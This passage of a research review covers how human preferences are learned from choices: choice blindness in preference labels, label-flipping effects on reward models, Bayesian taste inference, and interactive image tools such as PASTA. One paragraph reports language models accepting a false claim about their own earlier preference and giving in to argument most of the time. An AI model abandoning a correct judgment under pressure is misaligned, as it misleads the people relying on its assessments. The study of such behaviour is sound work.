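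Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to the kind of comparison used to train chat assistants. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and justified half of their choices on a separate page. On four of those pages, the answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" was the one they had rejected, and the one they had chosen was no longer visible. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

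Language models sorted the justifications by the answer they described, with manual checks:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When later shown the other answer, which simply called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

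The 69 cases in the second row are harder to explain if people had no preference. These participants were shown the answer they had not chosen, yet gave reasons that fitted the one they had. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) counts a clear reference to the original choice as noticing the swap. By that rule, Wu's participants may have noticed as many as 87 of the 200 swaps, or 43.5%.

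Wu also tested 15 language models as replacements for human judges, telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, but some of them relied on their earlier reasoning in the conversation to resist it. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead argued for the rejected answer, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

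### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels, then tested them on comparisons with the original labels. For the smaller of two models, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, 20% by 2.5 points and 30% by 4.5 points. Flipping 50%, which leaves pure noise, lowered it by only 17.4 points, because the model trained on the original labels was not very accurate to begin with.

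The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

Bradley-Terry arithmetic explains most of this contrast. Suppose people pick answer A over answer B with probability p, and Wu flips a fraction s of the labels. A then wins a share of p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, A's share falls from 90% to 74%, and its log odds roughly halve, from 2.2 to 1.05. Accuracy measures only which answer is ahead, and A still is. The smaller gap itself matters only to a system that uses the strength of preferences.

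With limited data, flipped labels also make the model's ranking of outputs less accurate. Flipping 10% of the labels changed which output the smaller model ranked higher in 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared when half were wrong. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

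Labeling errors did the most harm on close calls. Flipping the 30% of labels with the lowest margins changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were flipped at random. Wu argues that people's preferences are least reliable on these close pairs. However, the test reversed every label in that low-margin group, while an undecided person would pick each side about half the time, so it probably overstates the harm from indecision.

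The larger gap in the argument is that the second experiment measures how much damage wrong labels could do without anyone noticing, but the first doesn't establish how many labels are wrong. The swaps happened after participants had clicked, and an ordinary annotation platform would keep the original click, so someone who overlooks a swap on the next page may still have provided a good label.

### Why people let a swap pass

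People may forget which option they chose. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, tested 37 students about 15 minutes after they had chosen between faces. The students recognised faces from swapped trials about equally well whether they had noticed the swap (92.5%) or missed it (89.1%), so they had looked at the faces properly. But when asked whether they had chosen a face, they were right 72.6% of the time after swaps they had noticed and 43.6% after swaps they had missed. They may have missed the swap because they had already forgotten their choice, or the swap may have given them a false memory of it.

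Some people notice that their choice has been swapped and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues swapped eight choices for each of 41 people judging photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms, and their pupils had widened on those trials, a sign of surprise. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that someone missed the swap. People do miss some swaps, though. When the researchers used faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

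Wu's participants may have behaved similarly, since nine who never objected described the swaps in a final questionnaire. Wu replies that failing to object corrupts the data whatever the reason, but that would be true only if the platform recorded the swapped answer.

People may also miss swaps because little is at stake, although incentives made no difference to detection in the jam and tea study, as The Psychologist reported, or in Grassi and colleagues' experiment with photographs. Caring about the options may matter more than a prize. In an earlier study, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. Wu's participants were judging answers to strangers' questions and agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests weak preferences or little attention.

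### Choosing again after a delay

Repeated questions can help show whether a settled preference existed before the choice, just as they can separate noise from disagreement in a group. The researcher would swap some choices, leave others unchanged, and have people choose again from the same pairs once they had forgotten their first answers.

| Explanation for missing the swap | Same choice later, no swap | Same choice later, after a swap |
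|---|---|---|
| No preference | About half the time | About half the time |
| A settled preference, with forgetting or politeness | Usually | Usually |
| A preference that the swap changed | Usually | Less often |

Johansson and colleagues found results that fit the last row, and they cite the 93.3% consistency as evidence against the first. But their participants chose again in the same session, when people with no preference might repeat whatever they think they chose. Wu did not repeat any choices and leaves this test to future work.

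Evidence from longer delays is mixed. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers on political issues, their attitudes were still shifted a week later. A false belief about one's own past opinion may last longer than the shift that occurs during an ordinary decision.

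Even a delayed test without swaps can be hard to interpret. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement after three days. Ignoring ties, this would happen if people had a settled preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if they favored one output 80% of the time on every pair. A third round would separate these cases, because people with settled preferences would keep giving the same answer.

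People probably rely on settled preferences more for some pairs than for others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's repeated answers were less stable on scenarios they found difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from no attitude, to preferences constructed on the spot, to genuine preferences. They suggest testing whether an answer stays the same over time and when the wording or order changes.

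### Intent that forms during the interaction

A preference that forms during the task can still be worth serving. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes an image tool that asks users to choose between visual options. One user said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". Another began with a 21-word request for a bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. After six rounds, the request was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture.

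This user may have discovered a liking for pop art, or may have accepted a suggestion that seemed good enough. Participants typed their own answer in fewer than 5% of responses. Wen and colleagues say that the options may have covered what most people wanted, or that typing may have been too much effort. Changing the order of the questions would help distinguish discovery from suggestion. A user who had wanted pop art all along should end up with it in either order, while a user building the room from whatever options appeared might end up with a different room.

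The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes users already have preferences before they choose. A system built on that assumption can misread early clicks on photographs, which may only mean that the user is curious to see more of them. Suppose a user clicks photographs in the first three pairs and watercolours in the next three, and picks the medium they currently want 90% of the time. A system that assumes a fixed preference, and initially treats both media as equally likely, calculates a 50% probability that the user wants watercolours. If it halves the weight of every earlier click each time a new one arrives, that probability is 97%.

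That discount makes the estimate less accurate if the preference was fixed all along. After five clicks on watercolours and one mistaken click at the end, the first system would still assign watercolour a probability above 99.9%, while the second would assign it 48%. An interface can avoid some of this guesswork with separate buttons for "show me more like this" and "use this one", so that users can explore without appearing to commit themselves.

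## Learning one person's taste from a series of choices

Halving the weight of every earlier click lets a system follow a user who is changing their mind, but it also means that the whole history never counts for more than two clicks. If a taste lasts, as a liking for short answers might, the system can let the evidence build up instead. Bayes' rule then gives

P(taste, given all the choices) ∝ P(taste) × P(choice 1, given taste) × … × P(choice n, given taste)

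where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term is the prior, and each choice contributes one more factor.

Suppose a user favours either watercolours or photographs by a utility gap of 1. Each click on a watercolour multiplies the odds that they favour watercolours by about 2.7, and each click on a photograph divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, three more clicks on watercolours than on photographs bring the probability to 95%.

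The formula assumes that taste stays fixed and that choices are independent given the taste, meaning that if we already knew the taste, one choice wouldn't help us predict the next. The independence assumption often fails when choices come close together. If the hiking club's secretary spends an evening on five posters for a children's walk and picks a cartoon each time, the formula counts five separate pieces of evidence that the secretary likes cartoons, although all five picks reflect the same event.

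### What other users contribute

When a history is short, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a system with many users can base its prior on their tastes. Suppose 90% of users favour photographs and 10% favour watercolours, again by a gap of 1. The system's first guess is then right for most new users. But a user who favours watercolours has to pick them three more times than photographs before the system changes its guess. Since they pick the watercolour only 73% of the time, this takes six or seven choices on average. With an even prior, one click on a watercolour would have been enough. A developer who looks only at average accuracy won't notice this delay for users with unusual tastes.

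A system can also learn from other users' records which tastes go together, so an answer about one feature can change the estimate for another. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use such correlations to predict the tastes of users with no history, which recommender researchers call the cold-start problem. They tested their method on simulated users who wanted answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. Each user cared about two to four of about 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions. The system asked about five criteria, predicted the user's views on the rest, and passed the resulting profile to a language model that wrote the answer.

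In one example, a user says they strongly dislike a conversational tone. The system infers that they probably like formality and asks about formal definitions next. A user who gives the opposite answer gets a question about humour.

The researchers scored answers on a scale from 0% for an answer written with no information about the user to 100% for one written with the user's full profile. Their method averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose what to ask. Using the average user's profile, which required no questions, scored about 75.5%. Five answers from the user therefore added only about five points, and the reinforcement learning model scored below the average profile in three of the four subjects.

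Correlations were essential to that gain. Without them, the system improved on the average profile very slowly, no matter how many questions it asked, because most questions concerned criteria the user didn't care about. The method needed about 12,000 parameters, while the language models it outperformed had 8 billion.

Learning from clicks would probably take longer. The simulated users answered direct questions about what they wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a choice between two finished answers is more ambiguous. These users were also consistent, which real users often aren't.

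### Ways to represent a taste

The simplest representation of a person's taste is a *user type*. Suppose half of past users were decorators, who pick watercolours and ornate lettering 80% of the time, and half were minimalists, who pick photographs and plain lettering 80% of the time. If a new user clicks on a watercolour, there is an 80% chance that they are a decorator. The chance that they will pick ornate lettering is then 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the system can predict their choice of lettering before they have made one.

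Types fail for people who combine tastes in an unusual way. If a user likes watercolours and plain lettering, their watercolour clicks count towards the decorator type and their plain lettering clicks count towards the minimalist type. The clicks cancel out, so the system can't settle on either type however many choices the user makes, and both types are wrong for this user. More types would help, but each one needs enough past users to define it.

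A system can instead give each user a *weight on each named feature*, such as length or the presence of a table. It can then represent any combination of tastes for those features, and users can read and correct the weights, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments with named dimensions. However, it can't learn a taste that none of the features describe.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid naming the features in advance. They assume that each user's utility is a weighted sum of a few *shared reward functions*:

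u(output) = w₁ × r₁(output) + w₂ × r₂(output) + … + w_J × r_J(output)

A neural network learns the functions r from the choices of many users. Only the weights w differ between users, so a new user's choices need to determine only a few numbers. On one dataset, accuracy improved little beyond six functions. With the functions fixed, estimating the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the user's choices.

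The weights have no meaning on their own, because doubling one function and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged. To interpret the functions, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label each one based on the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" matched traits the researchers had built into the data.

Learning the shared functions requires many users to judge the same pairs of answers. Few datasets contain such judgments, so the researchers mostly used language models to simulate users. On these simulated users, their method needed about 25 times less data from each user than training a separate reward model for each one. It scored 77% after 5 choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. A rival method, which uses a neural network to compress a user's choices into a list of numbers, was as good at the start but stopped improving,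 scoring 78%, 80% and 80%.

The researchers also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons, and in the last 15 the volunteers chose between its personalised answers and GPT-4o's default ones. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging for so few choices, especially as the shared functions came from simulated users. But the volunteers may have had shared tastes that GPT-4o's default answers didn't meet, so the result doesn't establish that the system learned individual tastes. Giving each volunteer answers personalised for someone else would have tested this.

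*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for estimating each user's weights in isolation and without any measure of uncertainty. The first criticism applies to how Shenfeld and colleagues handle short histories. They add a penalty that pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a prior centred on a user with no preferences. A prior centred on the average user would give better guesses for most people after two or three choices.

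### The value of 40 comparisons

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much people's tastes in chatbot answers differ and how quickly a system could learn them. They used 128,317 votes on 105 language models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and set aside a tenth of the votes for testing. Voters could choose one of two answers, declare a tie (17% of votes) or say both were bad (15%).

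In their model, the utility of an answer depends on its accuracy, as scored by another language model, on 13 features of its style, and on which model wrote it. Users differ in how much weight they give these things, and the weights also vary with the prompt. The "both bad" button adds a third option to the choice formula:

P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(0)))

where u(0) is the utility of rejecting both answers. If u(A) is 1 and u(B) and u(0) are both 0, the user picks A 58% of the time and rejects both 21% of the time. If both answers are worse by 2, the user still prefers A to B at odds of 2.7 to 1 but rejects both 67% of the time. The button therefore provides evidence of whether the better answer was any good, which ordinary comparisons lack. In this model u(0) varies with the prompt but not with the user, so there is no direct way to represent someone who is simply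 hard to please.

Tastes varied widely. A user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but the model estimates that 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. It also estimates that 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers. A prior centred on the average user is therefore a fairly safe guide to whether someone prefers longer answers, but it is almost no help in predicting whether they like emoji.

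The researchers then simulated 200 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. The learning system used that distribution as its prior but didn't know any individual's tastes. In each round, it showed the user an answer from the model that currently seemed best for them and an answer from a random rival. The user picked one or rejected both, and the system updated its posterior. Choosing the pairs this way doesn't bias the result, because the system's choice depends only on chance and on earlier clicks that the posterior already includes. (How to pick more informative pairs is a separate problem.)

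To measure progress, the researchers had the system pick the best of ten finished answers to each of 800 new prompts. They compared its picks with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Before any feedback, the system's picks won 53% of the time. A system with full knowledge of each user's tastes would win 65%. The first 10 comparisons closed 29% of the gap in average utility between the system without feedback and the one with full knowledge. The next 30 closed as much again, bringing the total to 58% and the win rate to 60%.

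The 65% win rate with full knowledge includes the 29% of cases where Gemini's answer was already the user's favourite, each counted as half a win. In the remaining cases, users would prefer the personalised pick 71% of the time.

Most of this benefit depends on having ten answers to choose from. When the system had to choose one model per user before seeing any answers, 40 past choices gave a win rate of only 53%. Describing the user's tastes in Gemini's prompt takes less compute. With known tastes, this won 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts, and tastes learned from 40 choices gave 63% of the utility gain that known tastes did. However, links accounted for 42% of the gain from known tastes, and the choice model counts a link in an answer's favor whether or not it works.

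All these win rates are predictions from the choice model, because the researchers collected no new votes. The simulated users chose by the formula the learning system assumed, with the same spread of tastes. The results therefore indicate how fast a system would learn if the model were right. With real users, the system would use some of its 40 comparisons fitting choices that none of its features capture.

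A more serious doubt is whether the tastes last. Arena identifies only some votes as coming from the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the estimates don't use this information. The figure for tables could mean that 42% of people never want one, or that everyone prefers to do without one 42% of the time. The votes would look the same either way, as with the anonymous clicks that Saravanan and colleagues analysed. In the second case, a user's past choices wouldn't help predict their next choice about tables. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume tastes persist, and say that testing this would require repeated choices by the same people over a longer period. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers provide only weak evidence, since they made all 30 comparisons in a row.

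### Whether language models update correctly

Many assistants include the user's earlier choices in the language model's input and don't compute an explicit posterior over the user's tastes. It is hard to judge in general whether the model learns correctly from these choices, but researchers can test this on tasks simple enough for them to calculate the ideal answer.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a simulated user has a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. The ideal assistant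 is a program that starts with all 624 equally likely and, after each choice, eliminates those whose preferences conflict with it.

After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. They also had people play the assistant for 48 of the users.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
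| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round. Extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help Gemma, and neither did telling it to reason step by step. Even when the prompt included the preferences that the Bayesian program had inferred, Gemma picked the right flight only 38% of the time, so it had trouble both inferring preferences and applying them. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

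The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version imitated an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. After five rounds, the first version of Gemma was right 61% of the time and the second 76%. The figures were 62% and 75% for Llama, and 53% and 68% for Qwen.

The Bayesian program's guesses make better training examples than answers that are always right, even though some of the guesses are wrong. A likely reason is that an assistant that is right in the first round answers before there is any evidence of the user's taste, so its example can't teach a model how far each choice should change its guess. The Bayesian program's guesses always follow from the choices so far.

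Training on flights also improved recommendations for hotels and for real products in a simulated web shop. In the shop, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with Bayesian training, even though nobody had built a Bayesian program for shopping.

With 500 human users, the untrained models did well from the first round but didn't improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to typical tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. In their later summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say that untrained models often just assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a model has a reasonable population prior but never revises it, so it will serve most people well but keep offering the cheapest flight to someone who has repeatedly paid more for a direct one.

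Real people also chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences. The Bayesian program handled this badly because it permanently rules out any taste that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless click can eliminate the person's actual taste. A likelihood that allows for errors, such as Bradley-Terry, would avoid this. The models trained to imitate the program were more accurate than it was.

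### What the trained models learned

A model could imitate the Bayesian program without estimating the user's taste. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained Gemma models do this. The version with Bayesian training made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. If a user's taste is fixed, the order of their earlier choices shouldn't matter, and shuffling it made no significant difference to either model.

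The researchers trained simple classifiers to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity, then put these estimates into the Bayesian program's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose by nine points, to 78%, for the model trained on correct answers, but by only two points, to 86%, for the model with Bayesian training. The model trained on correct answers therefore contained information about the user that it did not use.

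Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to resemble a strong preference on one feature, such as price. The model with Bayesian training then changed or kept its recommendation as the program would have in 77% of cases. The other model did so in 52%, close to chance. They conclude that the better model uses its estimates about as well as it could, and still falls short of the ideal because of the quality of those estimates. They caution that the classifiers may have missed information spread across many parts of the model.

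Another approach is to make the model write down its estimates. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small Llama model to imitate a Bayesian program that learns a simulated user's taste in films from ten comparisons. At each turn, the model first writes its estimate of the user's weights on eight attributes. Before making a recommendation, it also writes a score for every film. The researchers measured where the recommended film fell in the user's ranking, with 0 at the top and 1 at the bottom. Training improved the model's average from 0.50, no better than a random pick, to 0.10. The Bayesian program achieved 0.07, and the best result previously reported for a language model was 0.16.

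Besides the flight task, Li and colleagues trained models to work out hidden logic circuits and guess secret words. Training on two of these three tasks helped little with the third. The flight models did improve at hotels and shopping, but those tasks also involve inferring how much a person cares about each feature of a product. These models may therefore have learned a method for inferring tastes rather than a general ability to reason from evidence.

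## Choosing which outputs to show next

In the flight experiments, the researchers decided which flights the user chose between. A system that generates its own candidates can choose which ones to show, and it learns far more from some comparisons than from others. After the click on the first pair of hiking club posters, watercolour, warm colours and no people each had a probability of 0.30, and the system needs a different pair to distinguish between them.

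### What a second pair would teach

The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user from one more selection, measured in bits. The system can calculate it before asking:

information gain = H(click) − average of H(click, given the hypothesis)

H(click) is the uncertainty about which poster the user will pick. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew what the user wanted. Some would remain because users make mistakes and are sometimes indifferent.

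Suppose the system swaps the colours and offers a cool watercolour and a warm photograph, both without people. Either pick is equally likely, so H(click) is 1 bit. There is a two in three chance that the user cares about medium or colour. If so, the user follows that preference 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the click. If the user cares about whether the poster shows people, neither poster has an advantage and 1 bit remains. The gain is 1 − (2/3 × 0.47 + 1/3 × 1), or 0.35 bits.

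The table compares this pair with three others. The last column gives the chance that each poster has the attribute the user wants.

| Second pair | Information gain | Chance of the wanted attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cool watercolour or warm photograph, both without people | 0.35 bits | 63% and 63% |
| Warm watercolour without people or cool photograph with people | 0.21 bits | 90% and 10% |
| Warm watercolour or warm photograph, both without people | 0.14 bits | 90% and 63% |
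| Cool watercolour with people or warm photograph without people | 0.50 bits | 37% and 63% |

The second row repeats the first kind of pair, so the user's choice is fairly predictable. The third varies only the medium, as a careful experimenter might, but it is the least informative because a user who cares about colour or people has no reason to prefer either poster. The fourth is the most informative because it tests watercolour against both other explanations at once.

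If the system swaps the colours and the user picks the cool watercolour, the probability of "wants watercolour" rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and "wants warm colours" falls to 0.06. "Wants no people" stays at 0.30 because neither poster showed people. A third pair could then offer a watercolour with people and a photograph without them, in the same colours. That choice would provide 0.43 bits of information, and picking the watercolour would raise the probability of "wants watercolour" to 0.80.

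González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, recommend showing pairs where the system is unsure of the probability that the user will pick one output over the other, because more answers can reduce that uncertainty. They explain that always showing the pair with the least predictable outcome could mean returning to the same pair repeatedly. If two outputs are about equally good, the user's pick stays close to a coin toss however often the system asks.

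Choosing the best question one step at a time can also miss better sequences, since a less useful question now may lead to a much more useful one later. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) search ahead through possible sequences of questions and answers. In their computer studies, this reduced uncertainty more than the simpler rules they tested with the same small number of questions.

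### Pleasing the user or learning from them

The posters a user will probably like are often not the ones the system learns most from. In the pair that varies only the medium, the posters have an average 77% chance of having the attribute the user wants, but the pair provides only 0.14 bits of information. For the most informative pair, the average chance is 50%. A user who sees several pairs like this in a row may reasonably conclude that the system is getting worse.

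Information about the user also isn't always useful. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines a question's *expected value of information* as how much the question should improve the best recommendation the system can make afterwards. For the next poster, this value is zero for all four pairs, because a warm watercolour without people already has a 90% chance of having the wanted attribute, and after any of these questions the best available poster still has a 90% chance on average.

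Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) prove in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the conflict can disappear. They repeat the claim in the subtitle of a later paper, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!* They judge a set of options by the one the user will pick from it, not by the average option. Under very general assumptions, the best set to recommend is then also the best question to ask for improving the next recommendation. This is partly because the system can always recommend whatever the user just picked, so a set with something good for every plausible user is also a good question.

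In the poster example, suppose the user makes no mistakes on the second pair. If the system repeats the pair of opposites, one of the two posters always has the wanted attribute, so the user's pick has it 100% of the time. With the colour swap, the user's pick has it 97% of the time, because a user who wants people finds them in neither poster. But the swap gives 0.67 bits of information about what the user wants, compared with 0.47 for the opposites. The swap is therefore the better question for understanding the user, even though the opposites are better for making the next poster. The theorem covers a single question followed by a single recommendation, so it doesn't remove this conflict for a system that will serve the same person on other tasks.

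### PASTA

PASTA, an image-generation system from Google, learns from experience which candidates to show instead of calculating information gain. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A session works as follows:

1. The user types a short prompt, such as "A white cat".
2. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can also read images, writes 25 expanded prompts in five categories. One category might add detail and another might vary the breed.
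3. A smaller trained model, the selector, scores the 25 prompts and keeps the best four, with no more than one from each category.
4. An image generator makes four images from each prompt and shows all 16 in four columns, without the prompts.
5. The user picks a column. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for five turns, taking account of the earlier picks.

The selector learns to predict the user's satisfaction at the end of the fifth turn, so in principle it can favour a column that is unlikely to please the user now but will help later. However, it scores each prompt separately and values a slate at the average of the four scores. That average can't represent how the slate's members differ, which determines how much the system can learn from the user's choice. Much of the variety in a slate comes from the rule about categories.

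About 100 paid raters provided more than 7,000 five-turn sequences for training, with slates picked at random. Nabati and colleagues also built a user simulator that uses a fixed number of hidden user types, each with its own way of scoring images. Training alternates between estimating which type probably produced each record and adjusting each type's scores to fit the records assigned to it. The simulator's accuracy on the raters' choices levelled off at about 70%, with around 16 types. The simulator then produced over 30,000 more sequences.

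Learning types this way requires slates on which the types behave differently. If two types would make the same choices and be equally satisfied with everything the system shows, no amount of data can distinguish them, so the researchers merge them. The random slates help by covering a wide range of images.

In the main human evaluation, raters said whether each turn's chosen images were better than, worse than or the same as the previous turn's. The version of PASTA trained on both human and simulated data did best. The version trained on human data alone also beat the baseline, an untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the version trained only on simulated data did slightly worse than the baseline. *A collaborative approach to image generation* (Tennenholtz and Boutilier, 2025), a Google blog post by two of the researchers, says instead that the version trained on human data did not outperform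 the baseline.

The two accounts also differ on how PASTA did in a direct comparison of final images. The paper reports an 85% relative improvement over the baseline, while the blog post says that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's images. The paper's figure could mean that raters chose PASTA's images 1.85 times as often as the baseline's, in which case PASTA won about 65% of the comparisons, not 85%. When the researchers switched to a different image generator without retraining, the relative improvement fell to 20%, or about 55% of comparisons on the same reading.

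The researchers also could not assign raters to the different versions at random and at the same time, so differences between groups of raters may explain part of the gap in the turn-by-turn results. As with Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers, the comparisons do not establish that PASTA learned individual tastes, because training could have taught it to write prompts that most people like.

### The assumption that choice equals preference

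Nabati and colleagues formally assume that the probability of choosing a column equals the probability of preferring it. They acknowledge that position and earlier turns may also influence choices, but defend the assumption as an idealisation that proved useful.

A habit of picking the first column probably does the least harm in the training data. If column order was unrelated to content, the habit would mostly add noise when the researchers pooled thousands of sequences. It matters more in a live session, where the system has at most five picks to work out one person's taste.

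A click is also harder to interpret because raters were told to compare columns by the best image in each. A click on a column may therefore reflect one excellent image and three poor ones. It still counts in favour of the prompt that produced all four, although another run of that prompt might not produce anything as good.

The researchers' own tests give the clearest evidence that people choose in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce. With simulated users, the version trained only on simulated data scored highest, at 9.26 against 8.7 for the version trained on human data. With real raters, it was the only version that did worse than no training. Simulated sequences still helped when the researchers combined them with real ones. It is unclear whether position contributes to the difference, but the dataset would allow some checks because raters confirmed their picks and scored every column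 from 1 to 5 after each session.

### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, a tool from Wen and colleagues, asks about one named feature at a time. It represents what the user wants as a list of features and values, such as "style: watercolour". A language model fills in the first entries from the user's prompt, then suggests features the prompt left open.

To choose which feature to ask about, the tool gets a prior for this user from the language model. The model writes several complete descriptions of what the user might have in mind, all consistent with the list so far. If half of the descriptions of a hiking poster specify a watercolour and half a photograph, asking about the medium is expected to give 1 bit of information. If 90% include a mountain in the background, asking about the mountain is expected to give 0.47 bits. The tool multiplies each figure by a weight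 for how much the feature affects the result, and asks the question with the highest score.

The tool then generates an image for each option, using the same random seed and settings so that, ideally, only the feature being asked about changes. The user clicks an image or types another answer, and the tool adds the answer to an editable list. When the user is ready, a language model turns the list into a prompt.

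This score equals the information gain only if every answer is reliable and reflects a real preference. A user who doesn't care about borders will still click one of the options. The second term in the information gain formula would account for this, but the tool instead relies on the weight to avoid such questions.

Wen and colleagues first tested the tool on two benchmarks, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user could see a target image in the first benchmark and had a detailed written brief in the second. The table gives the results for the second, which has 29 professional design tasks. Scores measure similarity to reference images, so higher is better.

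| Method | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions picked by the language model | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Questions picked by the information score | 0.613 | 0.621 |

Most of the gain came from asking questions at all. The information score added little to the final result, and the margins of error for the last two rows overlap heavily. It did help the tool improve faster in early rounds, which matters to users with little patience. Gains were smaller on the other benchmark, with 30 more everyday images.

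In the study with people, 128 participants each worked on one design of their own for up to 15 minutes, half with the tool and half by writing and revising prompts by hand. Participants rated four aspects of alignment on seven-point scales, and the totals averaged 21.84 with the tool and 18.23 without it. The difference is an increase of 19.8%, or about 15% of the possible range of 4 to 28. The ratings covered how well people felt able to instruct the system and clarify their ideas, as well as how well it achieved what they wanted, so the totals don't measure only the match between image and intent.

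People needed fewer attempts to get an image they were satisfied with using the tool than with prompts written by hand (4.9 against 8.1), and reported workload didn't differ significantly. But tool users answered between ten and eleven questions each on average, and called only 53% of them useful. The comparison supports asking visual questions, but doesn't test whether the tool's method of choosing those questions helps.

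### What a click means in each system

In PASTA, the user chooses among four columns, each combining several features. If the chosen column has watercolours in warm colours, the system can keep both features for later outputs without determining which one the user liked. In Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, the user clicks to answer a question about one named feature, and the tool records the answer as a requirement.

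That record can include preferences the user may not have. Suppose the tool had begun the hiking club poster by varying only the medium, and the user had clicked the watercolour. The list would read "style: watercolour", but with the six original hypotheses, the probability that the user wants a watercolour would be 0.30, and there would still be a two in three chance that the medium doesn't matter to them. Participants could correct such entries, but only 58 of the 1,199 actions that Wen and colleagues logged were changes to a requirement.

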